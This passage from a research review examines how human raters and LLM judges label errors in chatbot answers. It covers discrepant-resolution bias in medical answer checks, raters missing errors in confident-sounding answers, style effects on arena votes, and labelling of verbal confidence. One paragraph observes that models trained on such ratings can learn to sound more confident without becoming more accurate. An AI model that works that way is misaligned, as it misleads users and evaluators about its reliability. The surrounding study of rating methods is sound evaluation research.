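| Only the automated judge reported an error | 389 |
| GPT-4.1 had orders to insert an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| First raters reported an error, but the judge didn't | 8 |
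| **Total** | **834** |

Everything else kept its original label. That left about 1,300 sections with claims that the first raters and the judge had all passed, and nobody looked at those again.

### What the first raters caught

Pairs of first raters gave a section the same label 85% of the time, but alpha was only about 0.15, largely because they seldom reported errors. Both raters reported an error in 2% of comparisons, neither did in 82%, and only one did in 16%. When one first rater reported an error, the other reported one only 23% of the time.

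To see who was right, Cecil and Freedman scored the first raters and the judge against the adjudicated labels. They used two standard measures:

Precision = real errors reported / all errors reported

Recall = real errors reported / all real errors

A rater with high precision raises few false alarms, and one with high recall misses few errors. "Real" here means real according to the reference labels, which the researchers built in three ways:

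| Reference labels | Sections | First raters: precision | First raters: recall | Judge: precision | Judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all first raters agreed | 1,339 | n/a | n/a | 2% | 83% |
| The same, plus medical experts' adjudication | 1,730 | 87% | 21% | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus fact-checkers' adjudication | 1,688 | 75% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

The first raters were usually right when they reported an error, but they missed about four in five errors. The medical professionals found only 12% of the errors that the medical experts labeled, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. This comparison is rough because the three groups rated different sections, but looking things up may have helped the students and researchers.

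The raters also seem to have missed largely different errors. If every rater had the same one-in-five chance of catching each error, a second rater would report an error the first had reported a little under 20% of the time, which is close to the actual 23%. Patchy attention can explain that pattern, but a few errors being too hard for anybody can't. On the one-in-five assumption, two raters would together catch 36% of the errors and five would catch 67%. Majority voting would lose most of that gain, because the other raters usually outvote a lone rater who spots an error.

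### The judge's precision, from 2% to 90%

Researchers who want clean labels often keep only the items on which all raters agree. Here that would have left 1,339 sections, six of which contained an error. The judge found five of the six, but it also reported errors in roughly 200 to 330 of the other sections. Because these counted as false alarms, its precision was 2%, low enough to make the judge look useless on this measure alone.

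After adjudication, the precision of the judge's unchanged verdicts rose to 90%. Adjudicators had decided that many of the sections everyone had passed contained errors, and the reference now also included the sections on which first raters had split. Adding the split sections can't account for the rise. The judge reported errors in 592 of the 834 adjudicated sections, and the medical experts rejected about 62 of these findings. Even if all 62 were among the 389 that only the judge had made, the experts upheld 84% of those 389.

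The reliability of the 90% figure depends on the adjudicators, who often disagreed. Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections and gave the same label 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05. Both found an error in 90 sections, and they agreed on clearing only 2. When one expert cleared a section, the other did so just 15% of the time. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, for an alpha of about 0.15. The adjudicators' agreement came mostly from failing sections, so it is as weak a sign of accuracy as the first raters' agreement, which came mostly from passing them.

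The two panels also disagreed on 27% of the sections. One answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. A fact-checker looked through the websites of major clinics, found no mention of this, and called the claim a fabrication. The medical expert said fatigue was a possible complication in some people. The expert seems more likely to be right, since a clinic's list of common symptoms may well leave out a rare one.

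Matching labels can also hide a disagreement. Another answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calories, and wrongly described some nutritional drinks. Both adjudicators recorded a major error, which counts as agreement in the data, but they disagreed about the calories. The fact-checker had found advice from a children's hospital that teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than others, whereas the medical expert thought many children did need two or three times the usual amount.

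### Whole-answer scores and section errors

Answers with a larger share of faulty sections tended to get lower average scores, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.39). Every rater gave the top score to some answers with three or more sections, and most of those answers contained at least one error. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was faulty, the most common overall score was still "fully accurate".

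Cecil and Freedman suggest that an overall impression can hide detailed errors. That may be true, but the first raters who gave the overall scores also missed most of the errors when they read section by section, so they could hardly have marked answers down for them. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that rating whole answers makes people more lenient, and better evidence that a high overall score from one or two readers doesn't guarantee accuracy.

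### The same check on another dataset

If first raters missed errors only in MDHJudgments, the fault might lie with its instructions or its staff. Cecil and Freedman therefore tried their judge on a dataset made by other people. Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026), in *MedExpert*, had clinicians check 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Cecil and Freedman took 124 sections on which their judge and the clinicians disagreed and gave them to medical experts:

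| Who had reported the error | Upheld | Rejected | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | 51 | 14 | 78% |
| Only the original clinicians | 32 | 27 | 54% |

One of the errors that the judge, GPT-5, found and the expert confirmed was in an answer about amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb with a needle. The answer told the patient that mild bleeding afterwards was normal. GPT-5 flagged vaginal bleeding as a warning sign, and the expert agreed that this was a major error. The same answer also told the patient that she would lie with her feet in stirrups. This is wrong but harmless, and clinicians looking for errors that could hurt someone might reasonably have left it unmarked.

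Cecil and Freedman accept that some of the 51 may fall outside what *MedExpert* was meant to record, and they don't present the result as an audit of it. The 78% is the share of the judge's extra candidates that one panel upheld, not the share of all the errors in *MedExpert* that the clinicians missed. In the second row, the new experts rejected nearly half of the errors that only the clinicians had reported. Either the clinicians raised many false alarms or the two groups had different ideas of what counts as an error, and the second explanation would also cast doubt on the 78%.

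The judge's success with false statements probably doesn't extend to missing information. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated judges could tell when *MedExpert* answers left out something a patient needed for safety. The best AUC was 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Many of the judges' false alarms were about gaps that didn't matter. On *MedExpert* and a set of HealthBench answers, when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. These judges were different models with different instructions, and the clinicians they were scored against may have overlooked omissions themselves. Still, a pipeline like Cecil and Freedman's would presumably find fewer useful candidates if it were looking for omissions.

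### How far the adjudicators were swayed

The most serious doubt about the 20% recall is that the adjudicators were told where to look and what to think. The first raters were instructed to expect most sections to be accurate, whereas the adjudicators' first question began by telling them that some reviewers had noticed issues with the excerpt. After reading the comments, medical experts who hadn't found an error got a second question, which began "Assuming the comments are correct". A doctor could answer that honestly without believing the critic. Experts who had already reported an error didn't get the second question, so the comments could lead experts to report more errors, but nothing prompted them to withdraw one.

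Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but wrong comment might have undue influence. They report the experts' labels before and after the comments, which shows how many labels the comments could have affected. The experts found an error in 65% of their judgements before the comments and in another 20% afterwards. About 12 points of this increase came from experts who had wanted to do more research, and 8 from experts who had seen no error.

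If all of those later changes were mistakes, the number of errors would fall by about a quarter. Even if none of the first raters' correct reports were in the sections that dropped out, their recall would rise only from 21% to about 27%. A harsher test counts only the errors that experts initially called major, which were 35% of judgements. Even if all of the first raters' correct reports were about these errors, their recall would be about 51%, so they would still have missed about half.

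This second test matters because the reference labels treat all errors alike. The experts described nearly half of the errors in their version as "too minor to matter". A recall of 20% for all errors is therefore much less alarming than a recall of 20% for dangerous errors would be. The study doesn't report recall for dangerous errors.

The test is also imperfect because the experts gave their first judgement after a hint that reviewers had found problems, and they could edit it after reading the comments. Still, they didn't accept everything they were shown. About two-thirds of those who saw no error at first kept that view, and the *MedExpert* panel rejected 41 of 124 candidates.

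### A definition that widened

The first raters and the medical experts who adjudicated looked for somewhat different things. The first raters' guidelines excluded checking references and had no category for missing information in a section. The medical experts' instructions counted a reference to a non-existent publication as a minor error and mentioned that comments might be about missing information or clarity. Of the sections in which medical experts found an error, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information.

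Cecil and Freedman point this out, so some of the "missed" errors were ones the first raters were allowed to ignore. But excluding citation errors might not help the first raters much, because they often reported them even though their instructions didn't require it. Adjudicators classed 21% to 29% of each group's comments as about citations, compared with 16% of the judge's. With those errors excluded, the first raters would lose some correct reports along with some misses.

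### Reviewing only the conflicts

Rechecking only the cases on which two tests disagree is called discrepant resolution, or discrepancy analysis, and medical statisticians have long known that it is a problem. The US FDA, which regulates medical tests, advises against it in its statistical guidance because two tests that agree may both be wrong. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

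Suppose 100 sections contain 20 errors, and a rater and a judge each catch 10, independently of each other. On average, 5 errors are caught by both, 5 by only the rater, 5 by only the judge, and 5 by neither. A perfect adjudicator who sees only the conflicts will confirm the 10 that only one of them caught. The reference then contains those 10 errors and the 5 that both caught, so the rater and the judge each appear to have a recall of 67% when their true recall is 50%.

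In MDHJudgments this bias makes the first raters look better than they are, the opposite effect to the bias from the comments. Its size depends on how many errors are in the roughly 1,300 sections that nobody reread. If 10% of them contain an error, that adds about 130 errors to the roughly 700 already counted, and the first raters' recall falls from 21% to about 18%. Cecil and Freedman say that benchmark error rates may be underestimates, and that they don't know how well their adjudicators would agree on a random sample.

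The judge has another advantage because it nominated many of the errors on which it was then scored. The FDA warns against comparing a test with a standard that incorporates the same test. Cecil and Freedman responded by running GPT-5 nine more times and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without adjudicating the new results. Median precision fell to between 81% and 83%, and recall to between 59% and 74%, depending on the model and the panel. Some of the new false alarms may be real errors that no adjudicator has seen. The recall figures are still too high, because the original judge chose many of the sections that went to adjudication and the new runs probably resemble it.

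A fairer test of the judge's recall uses only errors that people found without its help. Of the 402 sections on which first raters split, the judge reported an error in 203. Combined with the number of sections the medical experts upheld, this puts its recall on human-found errors between 46% and 60%, which is well below the 71% in the table but still more than twice that of a typical first rater. It seems safe to conclude that the judge finds many errors people miss but also overlooks many that they catch.

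### Reviewers who sided with the models

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, May 2026), a study of news summaries, reached a similar conclusion with weaker safeguards. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in two sets of summaries, *SummEval* and the smaller QAGS-C. A summary was flagged for review whenever the two models and the original human label didn't all match. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 flagged cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in *SummEval*.

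| Who disagreed with the other two | QAGS-C: reviewers sided with them | *SummEval*: reviewers sided with them |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, against the human label | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

The *SummEval* labels came from its three experts, and a summary counted as consistent only if all three had given it full marks. In 34 of the reviewed cases, both models flagged an unsupported statement in a summary that had passed this test, and the reviewers agreed with the models in all 34. The experts may have missed something every time, but Atasoy and colleagues say that the models' reasons may also have influenced the reviewers' decisions. The reviewers could see the original label, each model's explanation and the exact words it had flagged, while the experts' label came with no explanation.

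The procedure for settling disputes also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided the label, counting the original label, the two reviewers and the two models as one vote each. If both models opposed the original label in such a case, their label was bound to win by three to two. This can't explain the whole result, because the reviewers had independently agreed on 83 of the 100 *SummEval* cases. Even if the other 17 were all settled in the models' favour this way, the reviewers would have sided with the models in at least 38 of the 63 cases in the top row.

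Accuracy figures based on the new labels are harder to trust. Gemini's accuracy rose from 88% to 96% on QAGS-C, but the reviewers had read Gemini's arguments before deciding whether Gemini was right. Atasoy and colleagues also assumed that the original label was correct whenever both models agreed with it.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) carried out a blind review of four other datasets about whether a source supports a text. Two of the researchers relabelled the examples where a group of language models disagreed with the original labels. They worked in shuffled order and saw neither side's answer. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. By their published rates, they sided with the models in about 46% of the disagreements, compared with 71% and 87% when both models opposed the human label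 in Atasoy and colleagues' study. Blinding may account for some of the difference, but Nahum and colleagues also used older models and different texts.

The blind reviewers' agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.49, and rose to 0.85 only after they discussed their disagreements. Nahum and colleagues didn't recheck labels on which the models and the original raters agreed, so they may have undercounted the errors.

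### What a random blind re-review would add

None of these studies had reviewers reread a random sample of everything, including the items that nobody had questioned. For MDHJudgments, Cecil and Freedman could draw 200 of the 1,300 or so unreviewed sections, mix them with sections from the adjudicated pool, and give them all to new reviewers without comments or any hint that someone had found a problem. The total number of errors would then be:

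E = E(pool) + N × e

E(pool) is the number of errors found by blind judging in the sections that already had a conflict or a reported error. N is the number of sections that everyone passed, and e is the share of the sampled ones in which the reviewers find an error. If the reviewers found no errors in a sample of 200, the true share would probably be below 1.5%, or fewer than about 20 of the N sections, and the existing recall figures would need little correction for errors that everyone missed. The sample would also show how well adjudicators agree when most of the sections they judge are right, and how often they find fault with sections that nobody else had questioned.

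However, blind reviewers might miss the same errors as the first raters. The comment about ulcerative colitis gave an expert a good reason to change their mind, and without it the error would probably have stayed in the data, marked as correct. Several reviewers would therefore need to check every claim in each section against sources, which is expensive but feasible for a few hundred sections.

Measuring the effect of the comments requires a separate experiment. Researchers could show the same sections to two groups, one with the comments and one without, and include some decoys, which are plausible criticisms of statements known to be true. If adjudicators accepted 5% of the decoys, most of the errors they added after reading real comments would probably be genuine. An acceptance rate of 40% would mean that the judge's 90% precision largely reflects how persuasively it writes.

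## Whether a confident style hides factual errors from raters

Raters may accept a false answer because it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by having AI systems write in different tones and asking crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers marked about a third as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, although the researchers' own checks found at least as many in the assertive answers.

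Raters might prefer assertive answers, and they might also overlook errors in them. Only overlooking errors makes a measured error rate wrong, but most of the recent evidence is about preference.

### The same requests in five tones

Hosking and colleagues gave five models, all now well out of date, requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. They varied the style of the answers with hidden instructions. One was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a fifth group of answers had no such instruction. This produced 1,500 answers.

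The instructions sometimes changed the content of an answer as well as its tone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model began its cautious answer with "I don't know much about making sloe gin" and explained how to make ordinary gin. Its assertive answer gave a recipe immediately.

One group of Prolific workers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, a second group scored its overall quality, and a third scored how assertive and complex it was. The researchers told the first group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But these workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers marked 300 of the answers more carefully themselves.

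| Tone | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

These figures leave out refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious answers. The last column compares overall rates. It doesn't measure the crowdworkers' recall, because they may have marked some answers that the researchers passed. Crowdworkers also overlooked more misrepresentations of information in the request when the answer was assertive, but complex language had no such effect.

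The researchers' column is the weaker part of the evidence. It rests on 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see the tone. But even if the two tones had the same error rate, the crowdworkers should have marked errors about equally often in both, and they marked three times as many in the cautious answers.

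The way the researchers combined ratings may have exaggerated the effect. In their first experiment, they used the most common of four marks for each answer and counted a tie as half an error. They seem to have done the same here. If each rater independently caught 30% of the errors in cautious answers and 15% of those in assertive ones, the combined detection rates would be 22% and 6%, so a twofold difference in individual detection rates would look nearly fourfold.

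Agreement between raters gave little sign of this. In the first experiment, which used 900 answers and the same kind of crowdworkers, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is less affected by rare labels than kappa is. This was the lowest figure for any kind of error, but the researchers still called it good.

That experiment also suggests how tone could affect error marks. As an attention check, the researchers paired some answers with the wrong request. This didn't make the answers less accurate, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers. This was probably a halo effect, and an assertive tone could produce one that leads raters to mark fewer errors.

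### Liking an answer and missing its errors

The crowdworkers tended to prefer assertive answers, with a correlation of 0.68 between overall quality scores and assertiveness scores given by different people. Better answers may sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't prove bias. In the first experiment, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. The raters may not care much about facts, but they may also have missed the errors.

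Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured error detection directly. Each of 800 MTurk workers read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a pictured situation, and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The researchers planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in some explanations and left the others clean. They set the tone at random with words such as "might" or "definitely", without changing the reasoning.

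Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone made almost no difference to how much they agreed with the judgement or trusted the system, so a study that measured only those would have missed the effect of tone on error reporting.

The three percentages seem to include the clean explanations, because they average 46%, while workers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations and 16% of the clean ones. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably did hide some real errors. Judging moral explanations is a different task from checking facts, so it is uncertain how well this result carries over. Some workers may also have asked a chatbot, given what Xu and Malkin found on MTurk.

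The wording of an answer may matter more than a label beside it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged the accuracy of correct and incorrect chatbot answers. Answers with labels about confidence or sources were rated most accurate, but the differences between types of label were small.

### What voters reward

Far more data comes from public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", after which the site reveals the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Nobody asks voters whether the answers are true, so all the results from these sites measure preference.

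Chatbot Arena voters seem to like confidence. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly their votes favour different traits. Making more confident statements scored 0.10, about the same as being more factually correct (0.11), while acknowledging uncertainty scored −0.05. More structured formatting (0.17) and greater length (0.16) scored higher.

Compar:IA is a similar site run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,293 of its votes in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which covered recent models such as GPT-5.3. When two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one with more bold text (by one standard deviation) won about 53% of the time, after allowing for length and other features. The same difference in variety of vocabulary had a slightly larger effect. These advantages are small in a single vote, but a model that uses bold text in every answer benefits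 in every vote.

Citations are more worrying, because they are supposed to help people check an answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web, and voters favoured answers with more citations. It then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether the cited pages supported the claims. Irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.29). The obvious explanation is that most voters don't open the links, though answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other attractions.

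Researchers voting on answers about scientific literature on *SciArena* (2025) behaved differently from Search Arena voters. Supporting citations helped an answer but irrelevant ones didn't, and length mattered less than half as much. Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8. The researchers' expertise could plausibly explain the contrast with Search Arena, but the questions and answers also differed.

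### How a statistical adjustment for style works

Voting sites usually turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and predicts the winner from the difference in strength. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

P(A wins) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + Σ γ(f) × Δ(f))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Δ(f) is the difference between the two answers on a style feature f, such as length, and γ(f) is how strongly that feature affects votes. The computer estimates all the β and γ values together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in style from one request to the next. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than usual, length gets a positive γ.

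Suppose model X beats model Y in 64% of votes, X's answers are always one standard deviation longer than Y's, and length has a γ of 0.25. Without style terms, the difference in strength is ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.58. The adjustment attributes 0.25 of this 0.58 to length, which leaves 0.33. X's expected win rate between answers of equal length is then about 58%.

The first version of Chatbot Arena's style adjustment covered length, headers, bold text and lists, and length mattered most. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar adjustment that also covers loading time.

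When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the rankings for all the features in their study, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

The adjusted rankings aren't clearly better. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case the adjustment removes real quality. The original Compar:IA ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.64. Both drops could be due to chance, but neither shows any sign of an improvement. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right.

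Ratings adjusted for style can also remain closely tied to it. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Adjusting for style cut the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 rating points to 208, but the correlation between models' ratings and their typical answer length fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. The models that wrote more may have been better, since the lowest-rated ones often gave very short answers.

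The adjustment also covers only measured features, and the four that Chatbot Arena started with don't include assertive wording. Adding it would still not reveal errors that voters missed. Suppose two answers about penicillin have the same length, formatting and tone, but one says that Fleming won the Nobel Prize alone and the other says that he shared it. The adjustment does nothing because the answers don't differ in style. If voters don't know that Fleming shared the prize with Florey and Chain, the false answer wins about half the time, and the votes can't be used to detect the error.

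### When confidence is a fair cue

It can be reasonable for a rater to trust confident answers. If AI systems hedge more when they are likely to be wrong, tone is evidence about accuracy, and a rater who can't check an answer should use it.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, and raters compared the replies with an answer key. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so hedging is a real but weak sign of error. By the published rates, a rater who failed every hedged answer and passed the rest would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for a rater who passed every answer unread.

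Hedging was also a poor guide to which answers were guesses. The models often answered even when the question lacked the key detail. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

Tone is the wrong basis for a reference label, even when it is a good cue to accuracy. Suppose an AI system gives 100 confident answers and 100 hedged ones, and 20 of each are wrong, so its tone does not predict accuracy. If raters catch a tenth of the errors in the confident answers and half of those in the hedged ones, the study reports error rates of 2% and 10%. The system's tone then appears to predict accuracy, because the raters used it to decide what was true. When developers train models on ratings made this way, the models can learn to sound more confident without becoming more accurate.

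To tell whether tone is a fair cue or a source of bias, researchers would need to vary tone and truth independently. For example, they could write confident and hedged versions of "Fleming shared the prize" and "Fleming won the prize alone", so that both false versions contain the same mistake, and show each rater one of the four at random. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses a similar method to study warmth, by having a chatbot rewrite the same correct and incorrect answers in a friendlier style.

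Using the same mistake in both tones matters because some errors are much more believable than others. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which deliberately used hard questions, people agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers but only 67.2% of right ones. If the confident answers in an experiment happened to contain the more believable mistakes, the effect of those mistakes would look like an effect of tone.

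Half of the raters should also get a reliable source that settles the question. Once they have read that Fleming shared the prize, the answer's tone is no longer evidence of whether it is correct, so any remaining effect of tone on their labels is a bias. For raters without a source, some effect is reasonable, and researchers could compare its size with how well tone predicts errors in ordinary answers from the same system. In Sadi and colleagues' data, the odds that an answer was wrong were about 2.6 times as high if it contained a hedge. Raters who reacted much more strongly than that would be giving tone too much weight.

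## Labelling how confident an answer sounds

To test whether an AI system's tone matches its accuracy, someone has to label how confident its answers sound. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers labelled the same answers for correctness and confidence. All three raters agreed on whether an answer was right 94.35% of the time, but on how confident it sounded only 43.6% of the time, even though everything they needed to judge confidence was on the screen.

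### Three levels of confidence

The answers came from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook built for casual conversation and that is now long out of date. It answered trivia questions from memory. Crowdworkers who had passed a three-question test compared each reply with a list of accepted answers and gave it two labels. The confidence label had three levels, which these replies seem to fit:

| Level | Example |
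|---|---|
| Admits not knowing | Asked how many von Trapp children are in *The Sound of Music*, the chatbot said it wasn't sure and changed the subject to the book behind the film |
| Expresses uncertainty | Asked what kind of animal a garron is, a modified version of the chatbot replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard" |
| Answers confidently | Asked the same question, the original chatbot replied, "A garron is a type of lizard. They are native to the Americas" |

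A garron is a small horse, so the last two replies are equally wrong.

For correctness, raters labelled the answer as absurd or missing, wrong, right with something false added, or right. The researchers later merged these labels into right and wrong. If the chatbot ignored the question completely, the rater marked the reply "off-topic" and gave it no other label.

The two lower levels of confidence are hard to tell apart. BlenderBot's settings made it write at least 20 tokens, so it couldn't simply say "I don't know" and stop. The researchers later trained a version that could adjust its confidence on command. Told to admit ignorance about the von Trapp children, it wrote that it wasn't sure and then added, "I do know that there were eight children in the film". Told to express mild doubt, it wrote exactly the same sentence. A rater could defend either label, or point out that "I do know"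 sounds confident. (The film has seven children.)

### What 43.6% agreement means

Three raters labelled each of 2,000 answers:

| Label | All three agreed | At least two agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 43.6% | 97.6% |
| Correctness, four levels | 69.15% | 97.9% |
| Correctness, right or wrong | 94.35% | 99.4% |

The 97.6% looks reassuring, but three people often produce a matching pair by luck. If each picks at random from q equally likely labels, the chance that at least two match is:

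P = 1 − (q − 1)(q − 2) / q²

The fraction is the chance that all three people choose different labels, because the second must avoid one label and the third must avoid two. P is 78% for the three levels of confidence and 62.5% if "off-topic" counts as a fourth label. With only two labels, at least two of the three people must agree, so the 99.4% for right or wrong is almost meaningless. It presumably falls short of 100% only because of the off-topic option.

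The gap between 43.6% agreement on confidence and 94.35% on correctness also overstates how much harder confidence was to label. BlenderBot got only about 6% of these questions right, and raters agree more often by chance when nearly all answers get the same label. The published percentages imply that any two raters agreed on about 62% of the confidence labels and 96% of the correctness labels. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for how common each label was, is roughly 0.4 for confidence and 0.6 for correctness.

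Much of the disagreement was probably about the two lower levels. Mielke and colleagues trained a small language model on 2,000 labelled answers and tested it on others. It separated confident answers from the rest well, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.97. But when most raters had marked an answer as admitting ignorance, the model labelled it "expresses uncertainty" nearly two-thirds of the time. The researchers think the raters' inconsistency was the likely cause, and they merged the two levels in some of their later analysis.

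Raters could also agree on a confidence label that was plainly wrong. One question asked for the name of the tool used to sharpen a knife, and the chatbot replied that it was called a whetstone. That wording expresses no doubt, yet all three raters marked it as uncertain. The accepted answer was "steel", and two of the three marked "whetstone" as wrong. Perhaps the raters' own doubts about the answer affected how they judged its tone, the reverse of Hosking and colleagues' study, where tone seemed to affect judgements of fact. Having different people judge correctness and tone, and hiding the accepted answers from those who judge tone, would prevent this.

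### Combining the two labels

On a separate test set, BlenderBot answered about 29% of the questions confidently, and only about 14% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 answers, about 295 were confident, and 40 of those were right. Only 48 of the 1,000 were right overall, so about 8 of the other 705 were right, or roughly 1%.

BlenderBot's tone was informative, because its confident answers were more than ten times as likely to be right as its hesitant ones. BlenderBot therefore had some discrimination, but its calibration was very poor, since six out of seven confident answers were wrong.

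A three-level scale works well for a failure this large but less well for a small one. Nobody has defined what probability "confident" stands for, so a researcher has to choose one to calculate an expected calibration error. A better system whose confident answers were right 93% of the time would be underconfident if "confident" meant 90% and overconfident if it meant 99%.

Mielke and colleagues also tried to make the chatbot's confidence match its accuracy. They trained a program to predict whether an answer was right, and had the chatbot reword its answers to match the prediction. The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72, out of 3,793. Overall accuracy stayed at about 5%, so the improvement came from the chatbot sounding confident less often. With only 72 confident answers left, each one that raters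 mislabelled could also change the 38.9% figure by more than a percentage point.

### Putting numbers on tone

Later researchers mostly replaced the three levels with numbers, but they didn't all ask for the same number. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) asked for the probability that a paragraph gave its leading answer. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) asked how assertive a text was. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) asked for a range.

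| Study | What raters judged | Scale | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mielke and colleagues | Whether the chatbot admits ignorance, expresses doubt or answers confidently | Three levels | All three raters matched on 43.6% |
| Band and colleagues | The probability that the text gives its leading answer | 0 to 100% | Correlation between raters of 0.72 to 1.00 |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | How strongly and confidently the text presents its arguments | 0 to 10 | Correlation of 0.50 to 0.81 between each rater and the average |
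| Terranova and colleagues | The lowest and highest chance the AI seems to give its answer | Two sliders, 0 to 100 | Raters' ranges joined up for 88.6% of answers |

The last column uses a different measure in every row, so it can't be used to pick the best scale.

Band and colleagues trained a language model to include statements of confidence in its paragraphs. One paragraph gave a 70% likelihood that elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals are called "metalloids", 20% for "semimetals" and 10% for "semiconductors". A rater only has to copy down the 70%. Another paragraph began "I believe a tanager is a type of bird". For this one, the rater has to decide how much confidence "I believe" expresses. The researchers told raters to take the text literally and ignore what they knew about the subject. The worked examples contained only numerical confidence, to avoid suggesting how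 raters should interpret verbal expressions of it.

Of 117 crowdworkers, 32 passed a first test with one question, and the 15 who did best on a second test of about an hour went on to the real task. Both tests used unambiguous examples, so they selected careful readers, who may not interpret "fairly sure" as most readers would.

The researchers then dropped five of the 15 raters and deleted their labels because their agreement with the language model Claude 2.0 had fallen below a kappa of 0.40. This is hard to defend because Band and colleagues also used the agreement between people and Claude as evidence that Claude could stand in for human readers, and removing the people who disagreed with Claude was bound to raise that agreement. Even so, the correlation between the remaining raters' confidence scores and Claude's was only about 0.62 for the two models that hedged.

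The raters agreed more closely with each other. On about 50 paragraphs from each model, their confidence scores correlated at 0.89 for the final model and 0.72 for an earlier version. The correlation was 1.00 for a model trained without any statements of confidence, mainly because raters gave its unhedged text full marks for confidence.

### Assertiveness from 0 to 10

Ghafouri and colleagues had 14 people rate 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and explanations written by AI systems. The scale ran from 0, for hesitant or non-committal language, to 10, for language that "leaves no room for doubt". It is broader than Band and colleagues' question because it also applies to texts that don't contain an answer.

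Assertiveness is also slightly different from confidence that a claim is true or false. An AI answer that says very assertively that nobody has enough evidence to decide deserves a high assertiveness score, but it expresses no confidence in either verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding an "unverified" category to true and false.

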